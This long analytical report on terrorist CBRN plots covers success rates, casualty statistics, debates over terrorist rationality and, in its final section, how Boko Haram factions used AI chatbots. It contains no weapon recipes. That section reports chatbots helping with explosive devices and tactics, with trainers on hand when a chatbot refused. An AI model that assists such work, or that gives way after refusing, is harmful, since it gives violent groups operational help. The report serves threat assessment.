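Righetti reports that about 25 percent of the attacks in Europe and 11 percent of those in the United States in the Global Terrorism Database killed at least one person. In the list that Clauset and colleagues used, 32 percent of attacks worldwide did. Binder counts 284 attacks or attempted attacks with CBRN weapons, of which 65, or 23 percent, are known to have killed someone. The number of deaths is unclear in another 28.

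Righetti takes the European and American figures as a sign of poor planning, assuming that most attackers meant to kill. That assumption is doubtful because the database includes threats and damage to property, and someone who blows up an empty office at night may not have meant to kill anyone. Righetti does treat the figures as something of a lower bound on how often attackers succeed, but his reasons are that the police may be more likely to notice someone buying explosives than someone buying common biological equipment, and that some of the attacks may have failed for technical reasons rather than through poor planning.

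CBRN attacks have been about as likely to kill someone as European attacks in general. This is surprising, but it is probably because killing one person with a poison is fairly easy, while killing hundreds is not. Binder could confirm 546 deaths from the recorded CBRN attacks over 35 years, or about 16 a year. The 11 September hijackers killed more than five times that total.

### How far CBRN plots get

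Righetti used START's database to estimate how often plotters obtain a weapon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and a consultancy, used the same database in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* to estimate how often plotters go on to use a weapon. They needed a benchmark for judging attack plans that volunteers had written with an AI model's help. They counted only plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, which excluded people who only wanted to make threats and vague cases such as a laptop containing information on pathogens with no other sign of a plot.

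| Plots counted | Number | What the plotters achieved | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN (Righetti) | 581 | Obtained a weapon | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals | 82 | Obtained a weapon | 21 | 26% |
| Biological | 130 | Obtained a weapon | 26 | 20% |
| Biological, individuals | 48 | Obtained a weapon | 10 | 21% |
| Chemical (Gupta and colleagues) | 387 | Used an agent | 214 | 55% |
| Biological | 89 | Used an agent | 23 | 26% |
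| Radiological | 42 | Used an agent | 3 | 7% |

Everyone other than individuals obtained a weapon 48 percent of the time, and individuals did so about half as often. With biological agents, individuals succeeded 21 percent of the time and everyone else 20 percent. Perhaps a larger group's money and staff help with chemical weapons but do little for biological ones, which is roughly what happened to Aum. The numbers are small, though, and just over half of the biological events in the database involve toxins, which do not spread from person to person. Binder finds no attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used a biological agent other than a toxin. The 20 percent success rate in obtaining a biological weapon is therefore weak evidence about the chances of someone trying to start an epidemic.

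The rates also depend on how serious a plot has to be before it counts. Righetti notes that in Carus's survey of the twentieth century, eight of the 14 terrorist groups or individuals interested in biological weapons acquired one. That rate, 57 percent, is nearly three times the rate in START's data. An analyst who counts every idle inquiry as an attempt will find that terrorists nearly always fail, but would find the same people more capable by counting only determined efforts.

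Plots that cause many casualties are much rarer than plots in which an agent is used. According to Gupta and colleagues, 11 of the 387 chemical plots, or 3 percent, killed or injured at least 100 people. None of the 89 biological plots did, although four caused at least ten casualties. This doesn't rule out a true rate of 1 percent, which would produce zero in 89 plots about 40 percent of the time if the plots were independent. The database also begins in 1990, so it omits the 1984 poisoning in Oregon, which made hundreds of people ill and would have been the one biological plot above the 100-casualty threshold.

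The plots were also not independent. Binder attributes the three main surges in attacks to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two in all other years. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, where fighters may have territory, income and a supply of captured material. Individuals account for only 14 percent of events. The sample of 284 attacks is therefore good evidence about a handful of organisations but rather poor evidence about the lone actor in a threat model.

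### Education and skill

Binder concludes that the people in these cases generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills, but the evidence is limited. START's companion database names 541 people who used or tried to use CBRN weapons, and it has no information on the education of 393 of them. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education and 54 had some postgraduate education. These figures probably overstate how well educated CBRN attackers are, because journalists are more likely to mention that a suspect has a doctorate than that he left school at 18, and Aum's scientists are far better documented than most plotters. The most common field of study was medicine, including pharmacy, which would not necessarily prepare someone to make a weapon.

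Criminal cases suggest that low skill does not necessarily mean low harm. Twelve individuals in the same database each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Binder judges that the others probably did not. In a separate trial collection of 71 criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, he counts at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Some of these criminals did not intend so many casualties but were ignorant of the danger or indifferent to it. Many had access to dangerous material through their work. An unskilled person can evidently do a lot of damage with material that already exists, although making a biological weapon is a different task. A base rate for "terrorists" leaves these criminals out.

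*Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi, 2007), the best-known statistical study of education and terrorists' performance, examined Palestinian suicide attacks on Israeli targets between 2000 and 2005. Older and better-educated bombers were less likely to fail and tended to cause more casualties. Their organisations also gave them more important targets.

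That last finding makes the effect of education hard to isolate. If commanders send their best people to the busiest places, an educated bomber will kill more people partly because more people are there. Commanders may also have chosen educated recruits who were calmer or more committed than others with the same schooling. The study is good evidence that general ability helps a person carry out a plan under pressure, reach the target and adapt if something goes wrong. But because a suicide bomber usually carries a device that somebody else built, the study provides little evidence about whether a degree helps anyone make a weapon.

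The attacker's willingness to die also seems to matter a great deal. Clauset and colleagues cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Pape of attacks between 1980 and 2001, in which suicide attacks killed 13 people on average and other attacks killed one. Organisations may reserve suicide attackers for crowded targets, so the choice of target may contribute to the gap, but the gap is very large.

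### Patience and secrecy

Fewer people have the patience for months of work on a difficult weapon than have an interest in one. For Righetti's report, Rose Hadshar read public accounts of bomb plots and biological crimes and judged how long each had taken to plan. Depending on the set of cases, between 46 and 58 percent of the plotters kept going for at least three months, and between 5 and 45 percent for at least a year. These figures are one reader's judgements from press reports, and the range for a year is very wide, but they suggest that a large share of plotters would stop or attack before a project as long as Endo's was properly under way.

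A plotter must also keep the plan secret, but most lone actors reveal something about it, and perhaps a quarter tell someone roughly what they are going to do. Righetti cites three studies of these disclosures, which researchers call leakage. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that 26 percent of lone actors disclosed specific intentions, and Ellis and colleagues (2016) found that 21 percent shared some details of the planned attack. Hamm and Spaaij (2015) put the share at 76 percent, but they counted any kind of leakage, so the results are compatible.

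A leak stops an attack only if the person who hears it takes it seriously and tells somebody, as the brother did in the hypothetical case of the bookkeeper. Relatives often hear angry talk that leads to nothing. The studies also rely on attackers the authorities eventually identified, and investigators look hardest for warning signs after people have died. Someone who talked, lost interest and went back to normal life would probably never enter a sample.

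Lone actors can go undetected for a long time despite this talk. In American data that Righetti cites from Smith and colleagues (2015), an average of 1,900 days passed between a lone actor's first preparatory act and his arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. About 80 percent of the lone actors went undetected for more than a year, as did half of the group members. Working alone makes secrecy easier, as it did for Breivik. But a lone actor may have done very little in those five years, and someone who buys one suspicious item and then waits is much harder to notice than someone running a laboratory.

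### A few attacks cause much of the harm

The average death toll is a poor guide to terrorism because the distribution is heavy-tailed: most events are small, and a few very large ones account for much of the total harm. Clauset and colleagues use human height to illustrate this. Almost everyone is fairly close to the average height, but if heights in the United States were distributed like death tolls, with the same average, about 10,000 Americans would be as tall as a male giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

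The 9,101 deadly attacks in their data killed an average of 4.35 people. The attack on the World Trade Center killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths in nearly four decades. Above a certain size, the death tolls closely follow a power law, in which each doubling of an attack's size divides its frequency by the same factor. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) fitted a power law to a later version of the data, with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The power law fit attacks that killed at least ten people, with an exponent of about 2.4.

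The exponent describes how quickly the frequency of each exact death toll falls. For attacks of *at least* a given size, the relevant exponent is one lower, or 1.4:

*share of these attacks that kill at least x people = (x ÷ 10)^−1.4*

Ten to the power of 1.4 is about 25, so attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. But attacks in each tenfold band kill about ten times as many people as attacks in the band below. Ten divided by 25 is 0.4, so each band adds about 40 percent as many expected deaths as the one below it. The table applies this to 10,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people.

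| Deaths in one attack | Expected number of attacks | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99 | 9,602 | 60% |
| 100 to 999 | 382 | 24% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 15 | 10% |
| 10,000 or more | Fewer than 1 | 6% |

This partly supports the view that a few unusually capable attackers determine the risk. Attacks that kill at least 100 people make up only 4 percent of the total but account for 40 percent of the expected deaths. Smaller attacks account for the other 60 percent, so it would be wrong to ignore them when considering ordinary terrorism. The last row is an extrapolation, because no attack in the data killed anywhere near 10,000 people.

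The share of harm that comes from the largest attacks depends heavily on the exponent. At 2.3, each band would add half as much harm as the one below, and at 2.5 about a third. At exactly 2, every band would add the same amount, and below 2 the largest attacks would dominate. For deaths and injuries together, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.51 in poorer countries but 2.02 in the industrialised countries of the OECD. Attacks in rich countries were less common, but a larger share of the harm came from the worst of them. The researchers suspect that politics explains this at least as well as technology, since most of the attacks took place in eight countries.

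They also fitted the curve to chemical and biological attacks alone and got 1.5, which would mean that each band adds about three times as much harm as the one below. This estimate is based on 19 attacks, and they think the casualty figure in their data for by far the largest, the Tokyo subway attack, is too high. If the estimate were reliable, it would be a strong reason to worry about little except the worst case.

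### Was 11 September an outlier?

The size of the 11 September attacks was less surprising than it seemed at the time. Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack that large or larger somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. They left 11 September out of the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample and used each curve to calculate the probability.

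Rough arithmetic with the earlier results gives a similar answer. Clauset and colleagues found 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, and fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.38 to the death tolls. The toll at the World Trade Center was 229 times as high as 12, so about one in 1,800 of these attacks (229 to the power of 1.38) should be at least that deadly. The expected number among 547 attacks is therefore 0.3, which gives about a 26 percent chance of at least one.

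The published range is wide partly because the shape of the curve is uncertain. The 2007 paper had rejected one common alternative to the power law, the log-normal distribution, but when Clauset and Woodard compared the curves for large attacks only, they could not tell which fitted better. The curves agree fairly well for attack sizes that are common and diverge for the largest attacks, which are rare but matter most.

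Each large attack depends on accidents and on decisions by particular people, yet the worldwide pattern stayed much the same for decades and appeared in attacks with guns, knives and explosives. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on their paper calls this regularity a puzzle, and suggests that counts of much smaller attacks can help estimate the probability of large ones.

Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones works only if both arise in the same way. Extending the 2007 curve to an attack with a million deaths gives one such event in more than 400,000 years. That number is almost meaningless as an estimate of the risk from an engineered epidemic, because a virus, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading after its maker is dead or in prison, and a record of bombings and shootings doesn't show how often someone might release one. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that CBRN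 attacks are especially hard to forecast because nobody has a tested model of how they come about.

### Attempts that nobody recorded

Any success rate depends on a count of attempts, and attempts are easy to miss. Investigators in Oregon took a year to recognise the poisoning there as an attack, and nobody noticed Aum's 1990 releases at the time. A plotter who fails in private and throws everything away leaves even less trace. The police may also keep quiet about a plot they have stopped. In the United States, state and local agencies have no general duty to report such cases to the federal government.

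The gap between public incidents and actual intent may be very large. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or about one every three years. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. An outsider can't tell whether these specialists have seen confidential cases or are overestimating a danger they think about every day.

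Unrecorded failures make terrorists look more competent than they are. In START's database, all 22 anti-abortion events reached the stage of an attack, compared with two of the 22 right-wing ones. Opponents of abortion may have chosen simpler methods, but even simple plots sometimes fail, so it is more likely that their abandoned plots never came to light. Similarly, Righetti mentions a study of 23 sophisticated, high-value heists, of which only five failed. Researchers pick such heists because they are impressive, so the study doesn't show that most robbers succeed.

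Other errors push the rate in the opposite direction. When a radioactive source went missing in Iraq, reports linked it to the Islamic State, but Leitenberg says that the group never had it. If a database records such a false alarm as a failed attempt, terrorists look less competent than they are. In START's data, 35 percent of the named attackers operated in the United States, probably partly because American courts are relatively transparent, so that share is not a measure of where the danger lies.

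Forecasts depend on how many people have secretly tried to use these weapons and failed. If many have, the wish to use them is more common than it appears, but the task is also harder. If few have, the recorded success rate is closer to the truth, but it describes a small and possibly unusual group.

### People who never tried

The most important omission is people who wanted to use such a weapon but decided it was too difficult. Even a perfect record of attempts would not include them. Righetti notes that the usual explanation for the absence of terrorist epidemics is that making a virus is technically hard, so few people try. If that is right, the rate of attempts is low partly because of the difficulty, and we can't assume it would stay the same if making a virus became easier.

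Suppose that 1,000 people would like to cause an epidemic, but each will try only if he thinks his chance of success is high enough. Ten would try at a 1 percent chance, 30 at 3 percent, and 200 at 20 percent. If the true chance is 1 percent and they all know it, ten people try each year, and the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI raises the chance to 3 percent, 30 people try, and the expected number is 0.9. Tripling the chance of success has therefore increased the risk ninefold. An analyst who assumed that ten people would still try would expect only 0.3 successes. At 20 percent, 200 people try, and the expected number is 40.

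Some evidence suggests that real plotters behave a little like this. Al-Qaeda's leaders took up biological weapons because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Binder found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in at least 12 they went on to plan a conventional attack. The brothers in Sydney switched from a chemical plan to a bomb and back again. Binder thinks other successful bombers and gunmen may have considered CBRN weapons first without anyone finding out. Some of these people might have stayed with their original plan if it had gone better.

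The trend over time, however, suggests that not many people are waiting for CBRN attacks to become a little easier. Laboratory methods became simpler and far more information went online after 2000, yet the number of recorded CBRN events has generally fallen since then, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. Righetti also cites research suggesting that COVID-19 did not make al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed the whole world what a virus could do.

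This is a reason to doubt that attempts would rise as steeply as in the example, but not a reason to assume that they would stay level. The improvements since 2000 mostly helped people who already had training. A novice's chance of making a virus was almost nothing and may have risen only slightly, which would tempt nobody. His decision to try also depends more on what he believes his chances are than on what they actually are, and a single well-publicised success could change many people's beliefs at once. Rates of terrorism have changed quickly before. Righetti reports that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that people with no connection to any group carried out about half of them.

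## Are terrorists rational?

If a new weapon became easier to make, whether more people would attempt mass murder with it would depend on what they want and how they make decisions. Many people regard terrorists, especially suicide bombers, as irrational, but many economists and political scientists disagree. In *Terrorism*, a review of the question, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) explains that "irrational" can mean failing to respond to incentives, acting against one's own narrow interests, or holding beliefs that are systematically wrong.

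A suicide bomber who gives up on a guarded building and picks an easier target is responding to incentives, even though he is about to sacrifice his life. If he also expects his death to free his country, and such deaths never do, he is irrational in the third sense as well. Caplan thinks the typical sympathiser, who supports terrorism without taking part, differs only slightly from the self-interested person in economics textbooks. In his view, active terrorists arguably act against their self-interest and hold inaccurate beliefs, and suicidal ones probably do.

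The evidence that terrorists do not act out of financial self-interest is fairly strong. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, cites a RAND study of al-Qaeda in Iraq's financial records, which found that members gave up at least half of their expected lifetime income, even after counting the salaries the group paid to the families of dead and imprisoned members.

Each kind of rationality affects a threat model differently. Someone who responds to incentives may switch weapons when a better one becomes available. The risk of dying from the work will not deter someone who ignores his own interests. Someone with false beliefs may spend years on a weapon that doesn't work, as Aum did. An AI adviser could most directly correct this last weakness.

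### Violence as a strategy

Martha Crenshaw argued in *The Causes of Terrorism* (1981) that organisations choose terrorism because they think it is politically useful. A group that is weak, unpopular and impatient may find violence easier and quicker than winning over a majority. Its immediate aims might be to get publicity, demoralise officials, keep its own members in line, or provoke repression that turns the public against the government. It can achieve any of these without getting what it ultimately wants. Crenshaw did not claim that every group plans well. The Russian revolutionaries who assassinated the tsar in 1881, for example, had no detailed idea of how his death would force his successor to allow reform.

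Kydd and Walter's *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) offers an explanation of how killing civilians could persuade a government to meet a group's demands. Anyone can make threats, so a weak group's threats are not very credible. If al-Qaeda had announced on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, few people would have paid much attention. An attack takes resources and involves risk, so it gives better evidence of a group's strength and commitment. Economists call this costly signalling.

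Kydd and Walter describe five ways a group can use such signals: to wear down an enemy, intimidate a population, provoke a government into overreacting, spoil peace talks, or outbid rival groups for support. Individual volunteers may want revenge, a reward in the afterlife or money for their families, but the organisations that send them usually have political goals. Of the 42 groups on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations in 2005, 31 wanted to replace a government and 19 wanted to change who held a territory.

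The best-known evidence that the strategy works is the political scientist Robert Pape's finding, cited by Kydd and Walter, that governments made substantial concessions soon after half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. The United States, for example, withdrew its troops from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut. The concessions may have had other causes, but a group looking for a promising method could reasonably have noticed the pattern.

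Groups also respond to new opportunities and defences. Crenshaw notes that Algerian nationalists took up urban bombing only when they could get plastic explosives. In 1907 Russian revolutionaries paid 20,000 roubles to an inventor working on an aircraft, in the vain hope of bombing the imperial palaces from the air. E-International Relations' *Is the Use of Terrorism Rational?* treats deliberate timing, careful choice of targets and switching between methods as signs of cost-benefit calculation.

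If terrorist groups weigh the consequences of their actions, governments may be able to deter them. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) argue in *Deterring Terrorism* that even highly motivated terrorists will avoid some actions that put their political goals at risk. Many of their supporters are less committed, and governments can deter these supporters with ordinary threats, particularly early in the long preparations for a major attack. A biological weapon would probably require long preparations, so a group that needed outside suppliers or scientists would be vulnerable to this kind of deterrence.

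### Seven puzzles

Max Abrahms compared the strategic account with the behaviour of dozens of groups since the late 1960s and found that it fitted badly. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, lists seven puzzles. By his account, terrorist groups:

- do not achieve their stated political goals by attacking civilians
- do not wait until peaceful options have run out
- reject compromises that would give them much of what they demand
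- keep changing their political goals
- usually leave their attacks unclaimed
- often fight groups with the same goals more than they fight their common enemy
- carry on after years of failure, or after their original grievance has gone.

When the Vietnam War ended, members of West Germany's Red Army Faction were "aggravated" at losing their cause and took up the Palestinian one instead. The Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state in Sri Lanka, spent part of the 1980s destroying other Tamil groups that wanted the same thing. Abrahms calculated that unknown attackers had carried out 64 percent of terrorist attacks since 1968, and a government can hardly give in to a group it cannot identify.

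Abrahms thinks terrorists mainly want close ties with other members, and that terrorism gives them those ties even when it fails politically, so he does not conclude that they are irrational. In a survey of 1,100 Turkish terrorists, respondents were ten times as likely to say they joined because their friends were members as to mention the group's ideology. Among 516 detainees at Guantanamo Bay, knowing a member of al-Qaeda predicted turning to terrorism better than believing in jihad did.

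Most of this evidence concerns why people join, whereas a threat model needs to predict which weapons a group will choose. Recruits who joined for companionship may still follow orders from leaders with a political plan. Abrahms does offer some evidence about leaders, such as a founder of the Red Army Faction who was asked what kind of society his group wanted and replied, "That is not our concern." But a leader can be vague about the society he wants and still know exactly why he wants to bomb an embassy. Crenshaw had also recognised that comradeship matters, and thought that relations within a group might influence its behaviour more than its members' personalities do.

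### Does failure show that the choice was irrational?

In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a 2009 reply to Abrahms, Erica Chenoweth and other researchers welcomed his criticism but argued that he went too far in rejecting strategic explanations. They said that competition between groups and groups' ties to supporters could account for his puzzles. Two of Kydd and Walter's five strategies illustrate how. A group that fears a moderate peace deal has a reason to attack during negotiations, and a group competing for recruits has a reason to look more ruthless than its rivals. These explanations are plausible, but an analyst with five strategies to choose from can find a purpose for almost any attack after the event.

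The two sides also measure success differently. Abrahms looked at 28 well-known campaigns and found that none had achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. His earlier article, *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, found that groups which mostly attack civilians tend to fail whatever their goals. He says his opponents' examples of success are really guerrilla campaigns against soldiers and diplomats. The Beirut bombing, which hit a military barracks, supports him. In an interview with E-International Relations, a politics website, he accepted that some attacks on civilians, including the 2004 Madrid train bombings, had won important concessions, but said very few groups achieve their demands.

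A low success rate does not by itself make terrorism irrational. Suppose that a small extremist party has a 1 percent chance of winning its demand through elections and a 4 percent chance through violence. Violence will almost certainly fail, but it is still the better option for someone who cares only about the demand. *Is the Use of Terrorism Rational?* distinguishes the process of deciding from the result, and concludes that terrorists often weigh costs and benefits and then choose something that does not achieve their goals.

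Whether terrorism is rational therefore depends on how well the alternatives work. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes later work by Abrahms that describes a comparison of 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, in which governments were significantly more likely to give way if a campaign avoided bloodshed. This is evidence against the rationality of violent groups, but it is weaker than it may seem, because a group of 30 extremists lacks options open to a movement that can fill the streets with peaceful protesters.

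Abrahms makes a good argument against the idea that terrorists simply overestimate their chances. People who misjudge an opponent should realize their mistake after a few years of fighting, yet some terrorist groups continue for decades. Pape himself wrote that carrying on with a method that never works would be "deeply irrational". The argument is stronger for long-lived groups than for a lone attacker, who may act only once and never have the chance to learn.

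### The methods terrorists leave unused

Branwen reaches a conclusion close to Abrahms's by looking at the methods terrorists choose. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* argues that simple methods, available to almost anyone, could kill far more people than a typical terrorist attack does. Individuals with no organisation and very little preparation have killed dozens. Stupidity or fanaticism might explain why one group overlooks such methods, but not why nearly all groups have done so for so long. Branwen infers that killing is not these groups' top priority.

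Branwen thinks terrorists prefer spectacular attacks for social reasons. The most effective plans would require members to separate and do dull work for years, which would "spoil the fun". He observes that people who talk idly about committing an attack always discuss the elaborate ones. He doubts that terrorists choose spectacular attacks because these spread more fear. As he remembers it, the anthrax letters at least doubled the terror that followed 11 September, despite killing very few people, so a group that wanted fear could have spread more of it with fewer resources.

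The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the deadliest individual killers against terrorist attacks in general. Some of the killers on Branwen's list, such as Breivik and the Orlando gunman, also had ideological motives. And most terrorists do use fairly simple weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bomb account for more than 80 percent of attacks in the last decade.

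The inference about motives is sounder, but supporters of the strategic account can accept it too. In Crenshaw's view, victims matter mainly for their effect on a larger audience, so a group may want to kill some people and still harm its cause by killing more. Abrahms cites polls showing that the British public became less willing to leave Northern Ireland after the Irish Republican Army (IRA) attacked them. Byman and Subrahmanian note that even the Islamic State had constituents, and would not have wanted a biological attack to harm large numbers of them.

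A low death toll therefore cannot show whether a group held back for political reasons or was never very interested in killing. It is evidence against the assumption that a typical terrorist picks whatever would kill the most people.

*Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Abrahms, 2015) reports that operatives become more inclined to attack civilians as they move further from the leadership and gain autonomy. This is a reason to expect less restraint from people outside an organisation's control. If leaders are the ones who worry about losing support, a technology that lets individuals do more without an organisation would weaken the restraint leaders impose, even if it made nobody more violent.

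### Why most groups copy

Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations. A failed experiment wastes money, embarrasses the group, and may expose a network or lead to the loss of a safe haven. Few members are skilled engineers, and a group with a reliable gun or bomb has little reason to take these risks. Even the 11 September attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism.

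Copying a method is much safer than inventing one, because others have already made the mistakes. Crenshaw noted that terrorism spreads partly through an image of success. A method can look attractive even if it did not cause the success. Algerian nationalists felt pressure to keep up with their counterparts in Tunisia and Morocco, whose violent agitation had been followed by independence in 1956.

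The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has proposed a theory, called lethal empowerment, of which new technologies violent extremists adopt. As Broekaert and Clarke summarise it in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, these technologies are usually cheap, easy to get, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and available off the shelf. They also belong to a cluster of new technologies that reinforce one another. Small commercial drones, which the Islamic State adopted, meet these criteria well.

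AI chatbots also meet most of Cronin's tests, but biological weapons do not. Nobody sells finished ones, and they are hard to make. Cronin's theory therefore gives more reason to expect terrorists to use chatbots for everyday tasks than for making exotic weapons. Broekaert and Clarke observed roughly this among Islamic State supporters, who began using AI for propaganda images in about 2023. A chatbot's advice could simplify part of the work on a biological weapon, but the weapon would still fail several of the other tests.

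The criteria describe what extremists have usually adopted, so they are less useful for predicting a rare exception. Aum chose weapons that met almost none of the criteria. Broekaert and Clarke also warn against treating early failures as proof that a technology is useless to terrorists. They divide adoption into four phases: clumsy experiments, refinement, a breakthrough, and a contest with the authorities. The pattern depends on people surviving to pass on what they have learned. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died.

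### If a deadlier weapon became easier to make

On the strategic account, some groups would switch to the new weapon, as the Algerian nationalists did when they obtained plastic explosives, but only if more deaths served their purpose. For a group that would lose its supporters by starting an epidemic, a successful attack is worse than no attack, so tripling the chance of success gives it no reason to try. The groups most likely to switch would have few supporters to lose or would believe they could control the weapon. However, Crenshaw identified a pressure to escalate, since groups have to go to greater extremes to shock audiences that have become used to terrorism.

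If Abrahms and Branwen are right, an easier weapon would change little, because people who want companionship already have it and a more effective weapon does not improve it. Members might still take up biology, even if the weapon was unlikely to work, because a secret laboratory could be an exciting joint project, as it may have been for some of Aum's leaders. AI could then be dangerous by helping them build a weapon that works, even if it prompted no new attempts.

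A third possibility is that people would copy the first successful attack because it brought fame or showed that the weapon worked. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* mentions a 2018 food-tampering scare in Australia in which the original culprit, who remains unknown, may have caused only a few of the cases and copycats the rest.

Imitation could make the number of attacks very sensitive to how easy they are. Suppose that each attack inspires an average of *k* others, each of which inspires *k* more, and so on. As long as *k* is below 1, the expected total, including the first attack, is:

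*total attacks = 1 ÷ (1 − k)*

If each attack inspires an average of 0.3 others (*k* = 0.3), one attack leads to a total of about 1.4, including itself. If AI enabled three times as many would-be imitators to act, *k* would be 0.9 and the total would be 10. If *k* were 1 or more, attacks would keep leading to more attacks until something stopped them, such as better defences or fading public interest. Nobody has measured *k* for biological attacks, and there may never be one that people want to copy.

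The three predictions are hard to tell apart in advance. The fall in recorded CBRN events since 2000 fits the view that easier access changes little. It also fits the strategic account if the weapons are still too hard to make, and the imitation account if nobody has yet set an example worth copying. For the same reason, a few years with few attacks after AI models become good enough to help would be weak evidence that easier access changes little.

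### Cults and lone killers

Some of the most worrying attackers fit neither the strategic account nor Abrahms's. Kydd and Walter list Aum's goals as seizing power in Japan and hastening the apocalypse. The first is an ordinary political goal, but a group with the second has no reason to hold back to protect its supporters or keep a government willing to negotiate. Abrahms counts Aum among the groups whose members joined mainly for solidarity. This may well be true of most of its followers, but it does not explain why Asahara, who gave the orders, wanted mass death.

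Lone mass killers are a poor fit for different reasons. Many have no demand that a government could meet, and they have no comrades. Abrahms assumed in his theory that members of organisations carry out nearly all terrorist attacks, but this is no longer true of jihadist attacks in the West. The FBI now has a category of "nihilistic violent extremists", who act mainly out of hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. Byman and Subrahmanian consider such individuals, along with cults, a bigger biological danger than ordinary terrorist groups, because many want mass casualties and have no constituents to worry about.

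These attackers most resemble the attacker in the threat models, who would switch to a deadlier weapon as soon as he could use it. But people who want mass death are not necessarily patient enough to pursue it. Branwen argues that true fanatics are very rare because most people, including most terrorists, are unwilling to give up everything else in life for a destructive goal. A lone killer who wanted fame would also have to convince people that he had caused the epidemic, which might be difficult if it looked natural.

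## Attackers who have used chatbots

Terrorists and other attackers have consulted AI chatbots since at least 2023, which gives some direct evidence of what they want to know. The best evidence about an organised group comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. Evidence about individuals comes mostly from police, prosecutors and AI companies. In the best-known cases the attackers used ordinary weapons, and nobody has measured whether chatbots helped them more than a search engine would have.

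### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram was deadly long before it used chatbots. The conflict around its insurgency has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Boko Haram has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and a group known as JAS. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of how both factions use AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members named six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese system DeepSeek.

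Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State taught ISWAP to use chatbots. They held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that a former commander first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these sessions. The trainers brought laptops, helped set up accounts, and stayed available when a chatbot refused to answer. JAS got its training through different jihadist contacts.

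Both factions then set up specialist units. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people, but *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room. The staff included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots, so they passed their questions to the unit, which asked the chatbots and sent back advice.

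A chatbot's answers probably help such a unit more than they would help a novice. An experienced bomb-maker can recognise advice that makes no sense, an ability that Kenney's explosives expert thought most readers of online manuals lacked. He also has materials, somewhere to work, and colleagues who can continue if he dies. Juelich's evidence is therefore mainly about moderately skilled people in an army-like group, and is only weak evidence of what a beginner could do alone.

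The units may also make the factions less dependent on particular experts. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse in Mosul as its engineers died. A group with an AI unit would keep its chatbot accounts and prompting methods after such losses, but it would lose what its bomb-makers had learned through practice.

### What the fighters asked about

Former members said that before an attack, they asked chatbots how to identify and maintain captured weapons and how to improve explosive devices. During the fighting they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that AI served as an "operational assistant", and that the fighters "really understood that it's a general-purpose technology" (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)).

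Much of this information was available elsewhere. Armies publish manuals for their weapons, and jihadist groups had been sharing advice on explosives for decades. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich told the news agency AFP that the new part was getting step-by-step instructions and being able to ask specific questions. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them while they worked and consulted the chatbot whenever they had a problem. Faisal Shahzad had no such help with his car bomb in 2010, and the Islamic State's human coaches often gave bad advice.

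Some of the reported benefits could have come from ordinary experience. One former fighter said that his side had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and that they had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. A commander who has just lost nearly a third of his force already has a strong reason to change tactics. He may have learned from the chatbot how to coordinate a smaller unit, or it may only have given him an argument for a change he was about to make anyway.

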